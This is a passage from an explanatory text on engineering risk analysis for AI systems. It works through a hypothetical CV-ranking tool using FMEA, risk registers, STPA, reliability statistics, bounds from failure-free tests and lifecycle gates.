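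The table separates some cases that have the same RPN. Scores of 10, 6 and 2 and scores of 2, 6 and 10 both multiply to 120, but the first combination gets a high priority and the second a low one. But the table still ranks the disability failure below the outage. In the version that Barsalou prints, the disability failure's scores of 10, 2 and 4 give a low priority and the outage's 4, 7 and 3 give a medium one. The disability failure would also have been medium if the team had scored detection as 5 instead of 4, so its priority depends a good deal on one person's opinion of a test.

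Krisper would replace scores with estimates of real quantities, given as ranges. Suppose that 400 applicants a month mention a disability and 40 of them belong in the top tenth. The team thinks that retraining will produce the fault once every three to five years, that the release test would miss it 10% to 30% of the time, and that the faulty model would then run for one to six months. Multiplying the 40 applicants a month by the low end of each range gives about one lost chance a year, and using the high ends gives 24.

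| Failure | Order by RPN | Order by severity first | Action priority | Estimated harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gaps | 1 | 2 | High | 2,160 lost chances |
| Outage | 2 | 4 | Medium | 24,000 delays of two days |
| Disability | 3 | 1 | Low | 1 to 24 lost chances |
| Dropped pages | 4 | 3 | Low | Up to 27 lost chances |

By the estimates, the employment-gap failure denies at least 90 times as many people a chance at a job as the disability failure does, but its RPN is only nine times as high (720 versus 80).

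To compare the disability failure with the outage, the team also has to decide how many two-day delays are as bad as one lost chance, if each outage delays 2,000 applicants. The team had already decided this, probably without anyone noticing, when it gave the lost chance a severity score of 10 and the delay a 4, making the lost chance two and a half times as bad.

A yearly average also doesn't show how much the harm varies from year to year. In most years the disability failure would harm no one, but in one bad year 240 people could lose their chance. Krisper therefore recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value at random from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the losses are to exceed any given amount, and managers can compare that with what they are willing to accept.

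The ranges may be guesses as well. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and one research scientist said of such risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". I think this uncertainty is a reason to use ranges, because managers can see from a range of 10% to 90% that nobody knows the likelihood, which they can't see from an occurrence score of 5.

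### The risk register

An FMEA is out of date as soon as the ranker changes, so somebody has to carry its results forward in a risk register, a maintained record of each identified risk and its owner, score, controls and status.

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), divides an AI system's life cycle into three layers. The first, risk analysis, produces the risk register. The second, software engineering, includes testing and produces the AI system. The third, measurement, produces a trustworthy version of the system, one that satisfies metrics for properties such as privacy and fairness. Developers move between the layers in both directions, so a bad test result during software engineering can lead them to add an entry to the risk register.

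NPL's register lists adverse events that might occur, by nature, likelihood and potential impact, along with the decisions people made about them. It is under strict configuration control, so nobody can quietly change an entry. Levene and colleagues consider a developer unlikely to deploy a system before resolving the risks in the register, but don't provide a worked entry. The four rows of the FMEA might turn into these:

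| Risk and scores (S, O, D) | Owner | Trigger | Control | Residual risk | Status and next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gaps (8, 10, 9) | Product manager | Ranker misses over 10% of the panel's choices who have a gap | Until a better model is ready, recruiters also read applications with gaps ranked 2,001 to 5,000 | About 50 lost chances a month, down from 180 | Open, trigger already met; 1 July |
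| Outage (4, 7, 3) | IT manager | Ranker offline for an hour | Second server | About three outages a year, each under a day | Server on order; 1 October |
| Disability (10, 2, 4) | Lead data scientist | This group reaches the top tenth at under 80% of the rate for others | Same test before release and monthly afterwards; older model ready to restore | 2% to 10% chance a year of losing about 40 chances | Monthly test starts in June; 1 July |
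| Dropped pages (8, 2, 3) | Software engineer | Any mismatch in the page count | Test of each supplier update on 500 CVs; monthly page count | One bad update every three to five years, costing up to 80 chances | Controls working; 1 October |

The owner of an entry has to be someone who can act on it, and that person can be hard to identify. One product manager told Rismani and colleagues that it was unclear whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking test datasets, and an ethics analyst said that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds. If the company made its ethics analyst the owner of the employment-gap entry, she might be able to report the problem but not fix it.

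A trigger is an event that obliges the owner to act. "Fairness concerns" would be too vague a trigger, because people could argue about whether any had arisen. Managers also have to decide whether to accept the residual risk, since fifty lost chances a month is still a lot.

Entries also tend to make people feel that someone has dealt with the problem. AIAG (2020) corrected its FMEA handbook on a related point, and the handbook now states that the risk of failure is unchanged if a team takes no action. This applies to an entry that has an owner and a date but an empty control field.

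### FMEA for ethical failures

The most developed attempt to extend FMEA to ethics is TAI-PRM, which researchers built for factories during ASSISTANT, a European project with five academic and seven industrial partners. TAI-PRM follows ISO 31000's process for managing risk, uses FMEA for the analysis, and adds eleven families of ethical failure. Robustness, safety and privacy are familiar engineering concerns. The others are bias, transparency, accountability, data governance, people's ability to oversee and overrule the system, its effects on society and the environment, and the values of its users. The researchers collected more than 130 failure modes under these headings from the literature and their industrial partners, to give engineers a starting point on unfamiliar topics such as data governance.

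The researchers also calculate one number for a whole component by multiplying each failure mode's RPN by its share of the component's failures and adding the results. Their worked example is software that detects workers' bodies and predicts what task they will do next. The software was at an early stage and had no failure records, so the team gave the modes in each family equal shares. The four robustness modes had RPNs of 80, 50, 75 and 25, which average 57.5. The two transparency modes had 100 and 200, which average 150, and the single safety mode had 50. The total was 257.5, which fell in the "tolerate" band for limited-risk components, and the team changed nothing.

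With equal shares, discovering a new failure can perversely lower a family's score. Suppose the hiring company's team has found only the employment-gap failure in the bias family, so the family scores 720. If someone then discovers the disability failure, which has an RPN of 80, the family's score falls to 400, although the ranker is as dangerous as before. Real failure records would reduce the problem, but a company doing its first analysis rarely has any.

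In the trials, industrial partners were able to use TAI-PRM, and the researchers refined it over several rounds of the partners' feedback. Partners stressed the human factor, and the researchers concluded that the lack of standards and certification for AI was holding back adoption. But the researchers reported no comparison with factories that did not use TAI-PRM, and in the worked example the analysis led to no change in the software. So there is little reason yet to think that TAI-PRM prevents harm, though its list of failure modes seems useful even if one doubts the arithmetic.

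### Can a violated right be a failure mode?

Ordinary severity scales weren't designed to measure harm to people's rights. In *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scoring table for production processes, the levels up to 8 describe how annoyed or dissatisfied the customer is, and failures that involve safety or government regulations score higher. The rejected applicant isn't a customer, so the harm to her counts on such a scale only if the company has broken a law, which a lawyer may have to decide. If most applicants with employment gaps were women returning from parental leave, the company's 8 might well become a 10.

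Part of this is easy to fix. AIAG recommends rating severity separately for the manufacturer's own plant, the plant it ships to and the end user, then using the highest of the three ratings. The hiring company could do this for itself, its recruiters and its applicants. It would then no longer judge how serious a failure is by comparing it with an outage that annoys recruiters. People interviewed by Rismani and colleagues wanted guidance on how far they should protect the company's interests as opposed to those of users and society.

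The severity score is harder to defend than the scores for frequency and detection. A company can count how often its ranker passes over disabled applicants and test how reliably it would notice, but no measurement would show that discrimination is a 10 and a lost page an 8. Schmitz, Akila and colleagues note in *The why and how of trustworthy AI* that even for fairness, where researchers have proposed more than 20 metrics, no official body has settled which to use in a given case or what value is acceptable.

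They suggest judging risk against a set of criteria instead of a single score. The developers first decide which areas of risk matter for the application, such as fairness in credit scoring, and describe when the remaining risk would be acceptable. They turn this description into criteria, with numbers where possible, and must then argue from tests and documents that the system meets them. They discuss any conflicts, such as one between fairness and accuracy, before the final judgement. For the ranker, one criterion might be that it misses applicants with gaps no more often than it misses other applicants.

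This seems to me the better approach. A violated right should have a row in the FMEA, because otherwise an engineer may never look for it, and scoring its occurrence and detection does no harm. But if its severity is multiplied by those two scores, good enough scores can offset it, as happened with the disability failure. If rights can't be traded off at all, as some people hold, the multiplication is also wrong in principle.

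### When no part has failed

Barsalou notes that FMEA also doesn't consider failures in which several events occur together, and a team that goes through a system part by part may miss harm that arises while every part is working. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than of chains of component failures, according to *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method for systems that learn by trial and error. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that a loss can occur even if every component in a control loop works properly.

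Suppose the company has told its recruiters to read 200 randomly chosen applications a month from the 18,000 below the cut. The ranker leaves out 300 good applicants, so each sample will contain about three of them and take days to read. After four months the recruiters conclude that the ranker is working fine and stop reading the samples. The model, the file reader and the sampling tool still meet their specifications and vacancies fill on time, but nobody is now in a position to notice the employment gaps.

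An STPA of this case would go as follows.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a qualified applicant's chance at a job, and the hazard is that the ranker passes over such people without anyone finding out.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The controllers can be people, teams or programs, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains. The head of recruitment instructs the recruiters, who report bad rankings to the engineers, who adjust the model.
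3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. A recruiter might not read the sample at all. She might read it with the ranks in view and be swayed by them, read it after the vacancies have closed, or give up after 20 applications.
4. They work out why a sensible person would do this. The recruiter believes that low-ranked applicants are weak, and almost everything she sees confirms it, because she meets only the people the ranker has favoured. Her manager also judges her by how fast she fills vacancies.
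5. They derive requirements. One way, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes, is to invert the hazard, so that it becomes a state the system must not enter. The company must never go a month without an estimate of how many good applicants it is missing.

The fourth step suggests an easy remedy, which is to give the recruiters a monthly estimate of how many good applications there are among the 18,000. Three in a sample of 200 imply about 270 in total. If the recruiters saw this figure, they would be less likely to think they were wasting their time.

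A good FMEA team could also have found this problem if it had included the recruiters in the system it analyzed and listed "reads the sample" as a step. It would probably have recorded the failure as the recruiter's and recommended a reminder. STPA has the advantage of leading analysts to ask what the recruiter knew when she stopped reading the sample.

### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Researchers have rarely tried both methods on the same machine learning system. Rismani and colleagues did so in a 2023 study of an image generator for artists. They held three workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author then carried out both analyses at three points: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and a filmmaker's use of that product. Each analysis took about 10 to 12 hours.

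| Point of analysis | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Building the product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47. With both methods, the researchers found a problem they hadn't seen in the literature: a filter for removing non-English text might also delete new English words from particular social groups, so the model would serve those groups badly. With STPA they also found problems between teams that no amount of testing the model would reveal. The responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, or the product team might never see what the output filter was blocking.

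The counts can't show which method is better. The researchers call the lists illustrative and incomplete, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. One person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. Above all, nobody knows which of the 94 items would ever have happened. The difference in the kinds of items found is more convincing than the counts, since one would expect an analysis of control and feedback to pick up communication issues between teams.

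The practitioners in the 2022 interviews liked the structure of both methods. Many were somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA. Participants noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. They expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before adopting it.

STPA can also leave a company with dozens of unranked unsafe control actions, because it is a worst-case analysis that doesn't estimate likelihoods. STPA and FMEA therefore complement each other fairly well. Rismani and colleagues advise starting STPA before FMEA, because relations between teams and systems are often harder to change than single components. FMEA can then examine the components. The results of both can go into one register. For the abandoned sample, the owner would be the head of recruitment, and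 the trigger would be any month in which recruiters read fewer than 200 of the applications below the cut.

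## Can an AI system's failure rate be measured?

The occurrence scores in the hiring company's FMEA were opinions. Someone judged that a faulty supplier update would arrive once every three to five years, but nobody had counted how often such updates arrived. Reliability engineers try to replace such opinions with rates estimated from tests and failure records. For an AI system, they first have to decide what counts as a failure and how to measure the amount of use, and both decisions are harder than the mathematics.

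### Reliability, hazard and time between failures

Let T be the time until a system first fails. Its reliability at time t is the probability that it hasn't failed by then:

R(t) = P(T > t)

If f(t) is the probability density of T, the hazard rate is

h(t) = f(t) / R(t)

The hazard is the rate of failure at time t among systems that have survived until then. Few people die at 105, because few live that long, so the failure density f is low at that age. But the hazard is very high, since most people who reach 105 die soon afterwards.

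Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, apply these definitions to AI, along with two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is operating time divided by the number of failures. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is total repair time divided by the number of repairs. Together they give a system's availability, the share of time it is working:

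Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

With its monthly two-day outage, the ranker runs for 18 of every 20 working days. Its MTBF is 18 working days, its MTTR is two, and its availability is 90%. If the outages come at random, with a constant hazard λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt) and the MTBF is 1/λ. The ranker's chance of running for a five-day week without an outage is then e^(−5/18), or 76%. Its chance of running for 18 working days without one is only 37%, even though its MTBF is 18 days.

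Mishra and colleagues estimate the reliability of a whole AI system by multiplying the reliabilities of its data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people. If each were 99% reliable, the system would be about 95% reliable. They point out that this assumes the parts fail independently, which is doubtful when they are closely connected.

### The bathtub curve

Many machines have a high hazard at first, as manufacturing defects show up. The hazard then falls to a low, steady level and rises again as parts wear out, so its graph is shaped like a bathtub.

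*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* and Mishra and colleagues both apply this curve to AI. Their example of an early failure is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages soon after its release in 2016. Their example of a random mid-life failure is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Their example of wear-out is YouTube's recommendations, which can become narrower as the system learns from users' clicks.

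The comparison is only an analogy, because a model doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the beginning, and that failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. On this account, the Uber crash was much like Tay's failure. The car's developers hadn't adequately trained it for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the fault was there on its first day, and only the timing of its encounter with such a person was random.

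A mechanic can replace a worn bearing with a new one of the same design, but reinstalling the ranker would not help, because the new copy would be identical to the old one. A model's age is also a poor guide to when it will start failing. The ranker might work for three years and then go wrong within a month because a popular job site changed its CV template. If the site changed the template back, the ranker would work properly again without any repair.

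*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* allows for some of this by suggesting that an AI system goes through several overlapping bathtub curves. But a curve that can restart with every release and rise whenever the inputs change would fit almost any record of failures, so it predicts very little.

Mishra and colleagues also propose a more useful measure, the mean time to data drift. This is the average time from a model's deployment until statistical tests show that the incoming data differ significantly from the training data. A company could use this figure to schedule its retests. But each deployment yields only one interval, so a company that released one ranker a year would need a decade to collect ten, and applicants' CVs might have changed considerably by then.

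### An early attempt with OpenAI's status page

To illustrate their framework, Mishra and colleagues used the incidents on OpenAI's public status page from 1 May to 21 October 2024. They counted 91 failure events and assigned them to parts of the system. Seventeen involved ChatGPT's code and software. Dividing the 173 days by 17 gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 10 days for that component.

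The paper acknowledges that its analysis is subjective and its data limited. Some of its figures are also wrong or inconsistent. It gives ChatGPT's failure rate as 9.8 per day, which would mean almost 1,700 failures over the period. ChatGPT had 17 failures in 173 days, so the figure is evidently per hundred days. The subtotals for the five subsystems add up to 90 instead of 91, and the components listed under computing add up to 17 instead of 23. A breakdown of ChatGPT's 17 software failures accounts for only 15.

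Rounding causes a further problem. Mishra and colleagues round repair times to whole days, and most outages are shorter than a day, so seven of the nine software components have a repair time of zero. They also calculate an impact score by multiplying severity by downtime. The most frequent ChatGPT failure, overload during high demand, has an impact score of zero, presumably because its downtime was also rounded to zero.

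Even if the count of 17 failures were correct and they came at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the MTBF would still be wide, from about 6 to 17 days. Mishra and colleagues also plot ChatGPT's failure rate over time and label the early part "infant mortality", though they call the labels "purely suggestive". That label fits poorly because ChatGPT had been public for about a year and a half by May 2024.

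The most serious limitation is that a status page lists outages and other service problems, but rarely wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues define failure as any deviation from expected performance, including incorrect output. If ChatGPT invents a court case for a lawyer, however, the status page still shows the service running normally.

Other incident records have the same gap. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft, finds that infrastructure is the main cause of incidents in its language model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the software that runs the model, with no category for wrong answers. An MTBF of 10 days is therefore useful to someone who needs ChatGPT to be online, but it doesn't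 measure how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong.

The OpenAI analysis also lacks a measure of exposure, the amount of use against which failures are counted. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) recommends counting calls to an algorithm instead of days, but the status page doesn't provide the number of calls. OpenAI reports availability as an aggregate across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and warns that an individual customer's experience may differ.

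Even with more data, the choice of measure affects which company looks more reliable. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 650 OpenAI incidents and 727 Anthropic incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, or about one a day for each company. Removing duplicates roughly halved the number of records, so the mean time between failures depends heavily on what counts as a single incident. Anthropic had 303 disruptions to developers that lasted between an hour and a day, totaling 838 hours, while OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. OpenAI therefore looks better by number of failures and slightly worse by time lost. Neither measure reflects how far a failure spreads from one service to another. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) found that failures spread less far at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

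### Failures per mile

Failures of self-driving cars are better recorded because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the car's technology fails or the test driver has to take control for safety. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same 479 disengagements by company and month.

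The raw counts are misleading because the companies drove very different distances. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but drove 2.7 million miles. Zoox had only 58 but drove less than 100,000 miles, so its cars disengaged about seven times as often per mile as Waymo's.

To look for improvement over time, Pan and colleagues used a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently. For company m in month t, the number of disengagements N has the distribution

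N ~ Poisson(e^(α + βt) × x)

where x is the number of miles driven that month. The company's coefficient α sets the initial rate per mile, and β is the trend. If β is negative, the rate per mile falls by the same proportion every month. Waymo's estimate was −0.021, which means a fall of about 2% a month, or roughly 40% over the two years.

Whether this was a real improvement depends on how much the monthly counts vary by chance. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Pan and colleagues checked this by calculating the dispersion:

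φ = [Σ (y − μ)² / μ] / degrees of freedom

Here y is the number of disengagements in a month and μ is the number the model predicts. The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus two, the number of coefficients. If the Poisson model is right, φ should be about 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance of the counts was about twice what it would be under the Poisson model.

Multiplying the standard error by √φ corrects for this, and raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. Before the correction, the estimated trend was 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold of two. Afterwards it was 1.3 below, and the data were compatible with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress.

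| Company | Disengagements | Thousand miles | Rate per 1,000 miles | Trend β (corrected standard error) | Dispersion φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | −0.021 (0.016) | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | −0.072 (0.012) | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | −0.146 (0.042) | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | +0.008 (0.023) | 1.12 |

Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction, at about 7% and 14% a month. Waymo's cars already had the lowest rate and may have had less room to improve, so the difference doesn't mean that its engineers were doing worse.

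The correction allows for the extra variation but does not explain it. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may have clustered in certain months, or that the fleet or its routes may have changed. Their monthly totals also do not show differences between vehicles, which Hong and colleagues had examined by modelling each car separately.

Using the table to choose the safest company would be risky. Cruise and Zoox tested in San Francisco, where a mile is probably harder to drive than on a quiet suburban road. Disengagements also depend on the driver, since a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one. If the car does something dangerous and nobody takes over, no disengagement is recorded.

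Still, this is a much better measurement than the status page's, because anyone can see what counts as a failure and how much driving produced the total. Pan and colleagues say that the same models would work for other AI systems if developers logged failures together with exposure. They add that collections of AI incident reports can help classify the causes of failures but can't give failure rates, because nobody knows how much the systems were used.

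The choice of exposure matters for the ranker too. Its omissions are 15% of the panel's choices but only 1.5% of all applications, so a company could make its ranker look much better by publishing only the second figure.

### What a test without failures leaves open

Common failures are fairly easy to measure. When the recruiters' panel picks 2,000 applicants and the ranker misses 300 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate is about 13% to 17%. For the 300 picked applicants with employment gaps, it is about 54% to 66%. If the month is typical, one month's panel is enough to show that something is badly wrong.

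Rare failures are harder because a test may not turn up any. Suppose the company counts it as a failure whenever the file reader loses part of a CV. It tests the reader on n CVs and finds no failures. If each CV has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The company can then ask how large p could be before a clean result would be surprising, say with a probability of only 5%:

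(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows among 20,000 applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 120 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
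| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One every five months |

After 3,000 clean tests, the system could still fail 20 times a month. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests, as many as the applications it receives in 15 months.

The first row shows the company's test for supplier updates. The update behind the bookkeeper's complaint damaged 6% of applications, and a test of 500 typical CVs would almost certainly catch a fault that common. But an update that damaged one CV in 500 would pass the test 37% of the time and then damage 40 applications a month.

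Requiring a perfect result can also lead a company to reject a reliable system. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the consumer's risk, that an unreliable product passes, from the producer's risk, that a reliable one is rejected. If the company demands 3,000 clean tests, a file reader that fails once in 1,000 CVs has a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails once in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of being rejected. If the company instead ran about 4,750 tests and allowed one failure, the consumer's risk would stay at 5% and the producer's risk would drop to 8%. The company has to set the number of tests and allowed failures before testing, or it could excuse any failure afterwards.

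The 3/n bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent. If the company made its 3,000 CVs by changing the names on 100 originals, and the reader handles all copies of an original alike, the company has in effect run only 100 tests. The bound would then be 3%, or 600 failures a month.

The second assumption is that the test inputs are representative of those in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers can't yet calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. If the ranker made no errors in a test on last year's CVs, that result would give no bound on its failure rate for CVs that use a new template.

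Even a representative test bounds the failure rate only for applicants as a whole. The 20 failures a month that are still possible after 3,000 tests without a failure could all affect the 300 well-qualified applicants with employment gaps.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

For some systems, even one failure in a million uses would be far too many. Regulators of civil aircraft have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems that add to the risk.

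Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

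Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and of another 10,000 only 9%. An observer would need to have already watched a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more. The same formula, applied to CVs instead of hours, gives a file reader that has completed 3,000 tests without a failure a 13% chance of getting through a month of 20,000 applications without one.

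A short test provides little evidence of a very low failure rate, even if the observer starts from a more optimistic position than complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will only test for a thousand. They found that she would essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before testing, so the test would add almost nothing to her confidence.

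Failure rates are hard to measure because a system can contain many faults that each appear extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. No practical test would find most of these faults, but across thousands of installations some would appear every year.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though these results are sometimes taken to set one. The hiring company can reach a useful bound for its file reader in an afternoon, but the maker of a flight control system can't reach the bound it needs.

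### Faster tests and harder tests

Butler and Finelli accept that testers can get around the limit by running tests faster than real time if the system receives inputs slowly. If a system with the same one-in-a-billion requirement received one input a day, and a tester could run and check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to 1.3 years. They set this possibility aside because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't reduce that rate.

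Most AI systems that make separate decisions are easier to test quickly. If the ranker takes a tenth of a second per application, it can process 300,000 in less than nine hours. It is harder to tell whether the results are right. A program can check that the file reader has extracted every page, but people have to judge whether an applicant belonged in the top tenth. At five minutes per application, 300,000 would take one recruiter about 14 years. Recruiters also disagree with one another far more often than once in 100,000 applications, so at that error rate the company couldn't tell the ranker's errors from the recruiters'.

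Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software generally in 2011. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which weakened one of their original objections. Their doubts had shifted to whether the testing equipment was trustworthy and whether the method for judging each answer was correct. If that method misses half of all failures, for example, the 3/n bound becomes 6/n.

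Another way is to make the tests harder. Engineers can run a mechanical part hotter than normal so that it fails sooner, then use a known relationship between temperature and lifetime to calculate how long it would last in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues describe equivalents for AI, such as corrupting the input data or simulating bad weather and faulty tools.

Harder tests are good at finding faults, but testers can turn the results into a failure rate only if they know how often the hard cases occur in real use. Suppose that 2% of CVs have unusual layouts. The company tests 1,000 of these, and the file reader fails on 50, or 5%. Unusual layouts therefore cause failures in 0.1% of all applications, or 20 a month. A random sample would have needed about 50,000 CVs to include 1,000 with unusual layouts. The estimate doesn't cover ordinary layouts, which need a separate test.

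Often nobody knows how common the hard cases are. Faddi and colleagues trained an image classifier and attacked it with noise designed to mislead it, in an experiment that Pan and colleagues summarise. They recorded how many images it got wrong at different noise levels as they retrained it. The results show how well the classifier withstood those attacks, but they can't be converted into failures per month, because the monthly rate depends on how often someone attacks it.

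Littlewood and Strigini think software lacks a good counterpart to temperature in any case. A metal beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but software that handles very strange inputs can still fail on a particular combination of ordinary ones. A ranker that handles badly scanned CVs in five languages might still fail on a clean one-page CV with an unusual date format.

### Using evidence from earlier systems

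Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as records of an earlier version or of similar products from the same developer. Bayesian methods let them combine this evidence with the results of a new test. Zheng and colleagues used two years of Waymo's disengagement and mileage records to estimate the failure rate of its self-driving cars, then calculated how many vehicles to test, for how long, and how many disengagements to allow. With good earlier records, a developer can justify a shorter test than the 3/n bound would require.

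The saving depends on the new system being like the old one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of similarity between two pieces of software, so it's hard to say how much an old record should count. They also find that a record of successes provides less support than people tend to expect. Someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should give the next attempt a probability of success of

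(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated probability that the next attempt will succeed is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either would alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic gain.

Analysts may also combine weak evidence into a very strong claim. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that intensive and expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness isn't the cause. He wants regulators, insurers and users to take these errors into account when they make decisions.

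An old record can quickly lose its value, as it did when the hiring company's file reader received a faulty update in January. If the supplier's previous ten updates had all worked, the formula would have given the eleventh a 92% chance of working too, and even that would have seemed cautious after millions of correctly read pages. But those pages were no evidence about the new version, because different code had read them.

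## How are risks controlled as an AI system changes?

A test result holds for the version that engineers tested and the kind of input they gave it. While the hiring company uses its ranker, it will retrain the model, install supplier updates and receive CVs in new formats. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier results. Engineers respond with lifecycle controls, which are checks, limits and decision rules tied to stages in a system's life.

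### Gates from design to retirement

At a gate, work stops until a named person has looked at specified evidence and decided whether it may continue. The company might use gates for the next version of its ranker.

| Stage | Evidence needed to pass | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Written purpose and operating envelope; an owner for every entry in the risk register | Head of recruitment |
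| Data | A second panel agrees with at least 90% of a sample of labels; enough CVs with employment gaps | Product manager |
| Training | On applications new to the model, it misses at most 10% of the panel's choices, both overall and among people with gaps | Quality manager |
| Installation | The company's server gives the same ranks as the development computer | Product manager |
| Trial | For a month, recruiters in one department read every application and find no new kind of failure | Quality manager |
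| Use | Weekly and monthly checks stay within their limits | Product manager, who can restore the old version |
| Change | New results for every test that the change affects | Quality manager |
| Retirement | Nobody still uses the scores; the records are in storage | Head of recruitment |

The quality manager decides whether to approve the model because a data scientist with a Friday deadline may treat 10.4% as close enough to 10%. Retiring a model also needs a gate, since a ranker can still affect people after the company switches it off. For example, if recruiters keep a list of past applicants ranked by their old scores, employment gaps will still count against the people on it.

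### What the NPL cycles add to software testing

Levene and colleagues organise this kind of work as two linked cycles. In one, developers design, develop and deploy the system. In the other, they carry out test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and can return to the design in response to the results.

Ordinary software teams already work in such loops, and Levene and colleagues expect most of these teams' knowledge to carry over to AI systems. The additions are mainly new kinds of tests. Checking ranks against a panel of recruiters is slow, and metamorphic testing avoids this by changing an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. For example, moving the hobbies from the end of a CV to the beginning shouldn't change its rank. If the rank changes, the tester has found a fault without needing to know the right rank.

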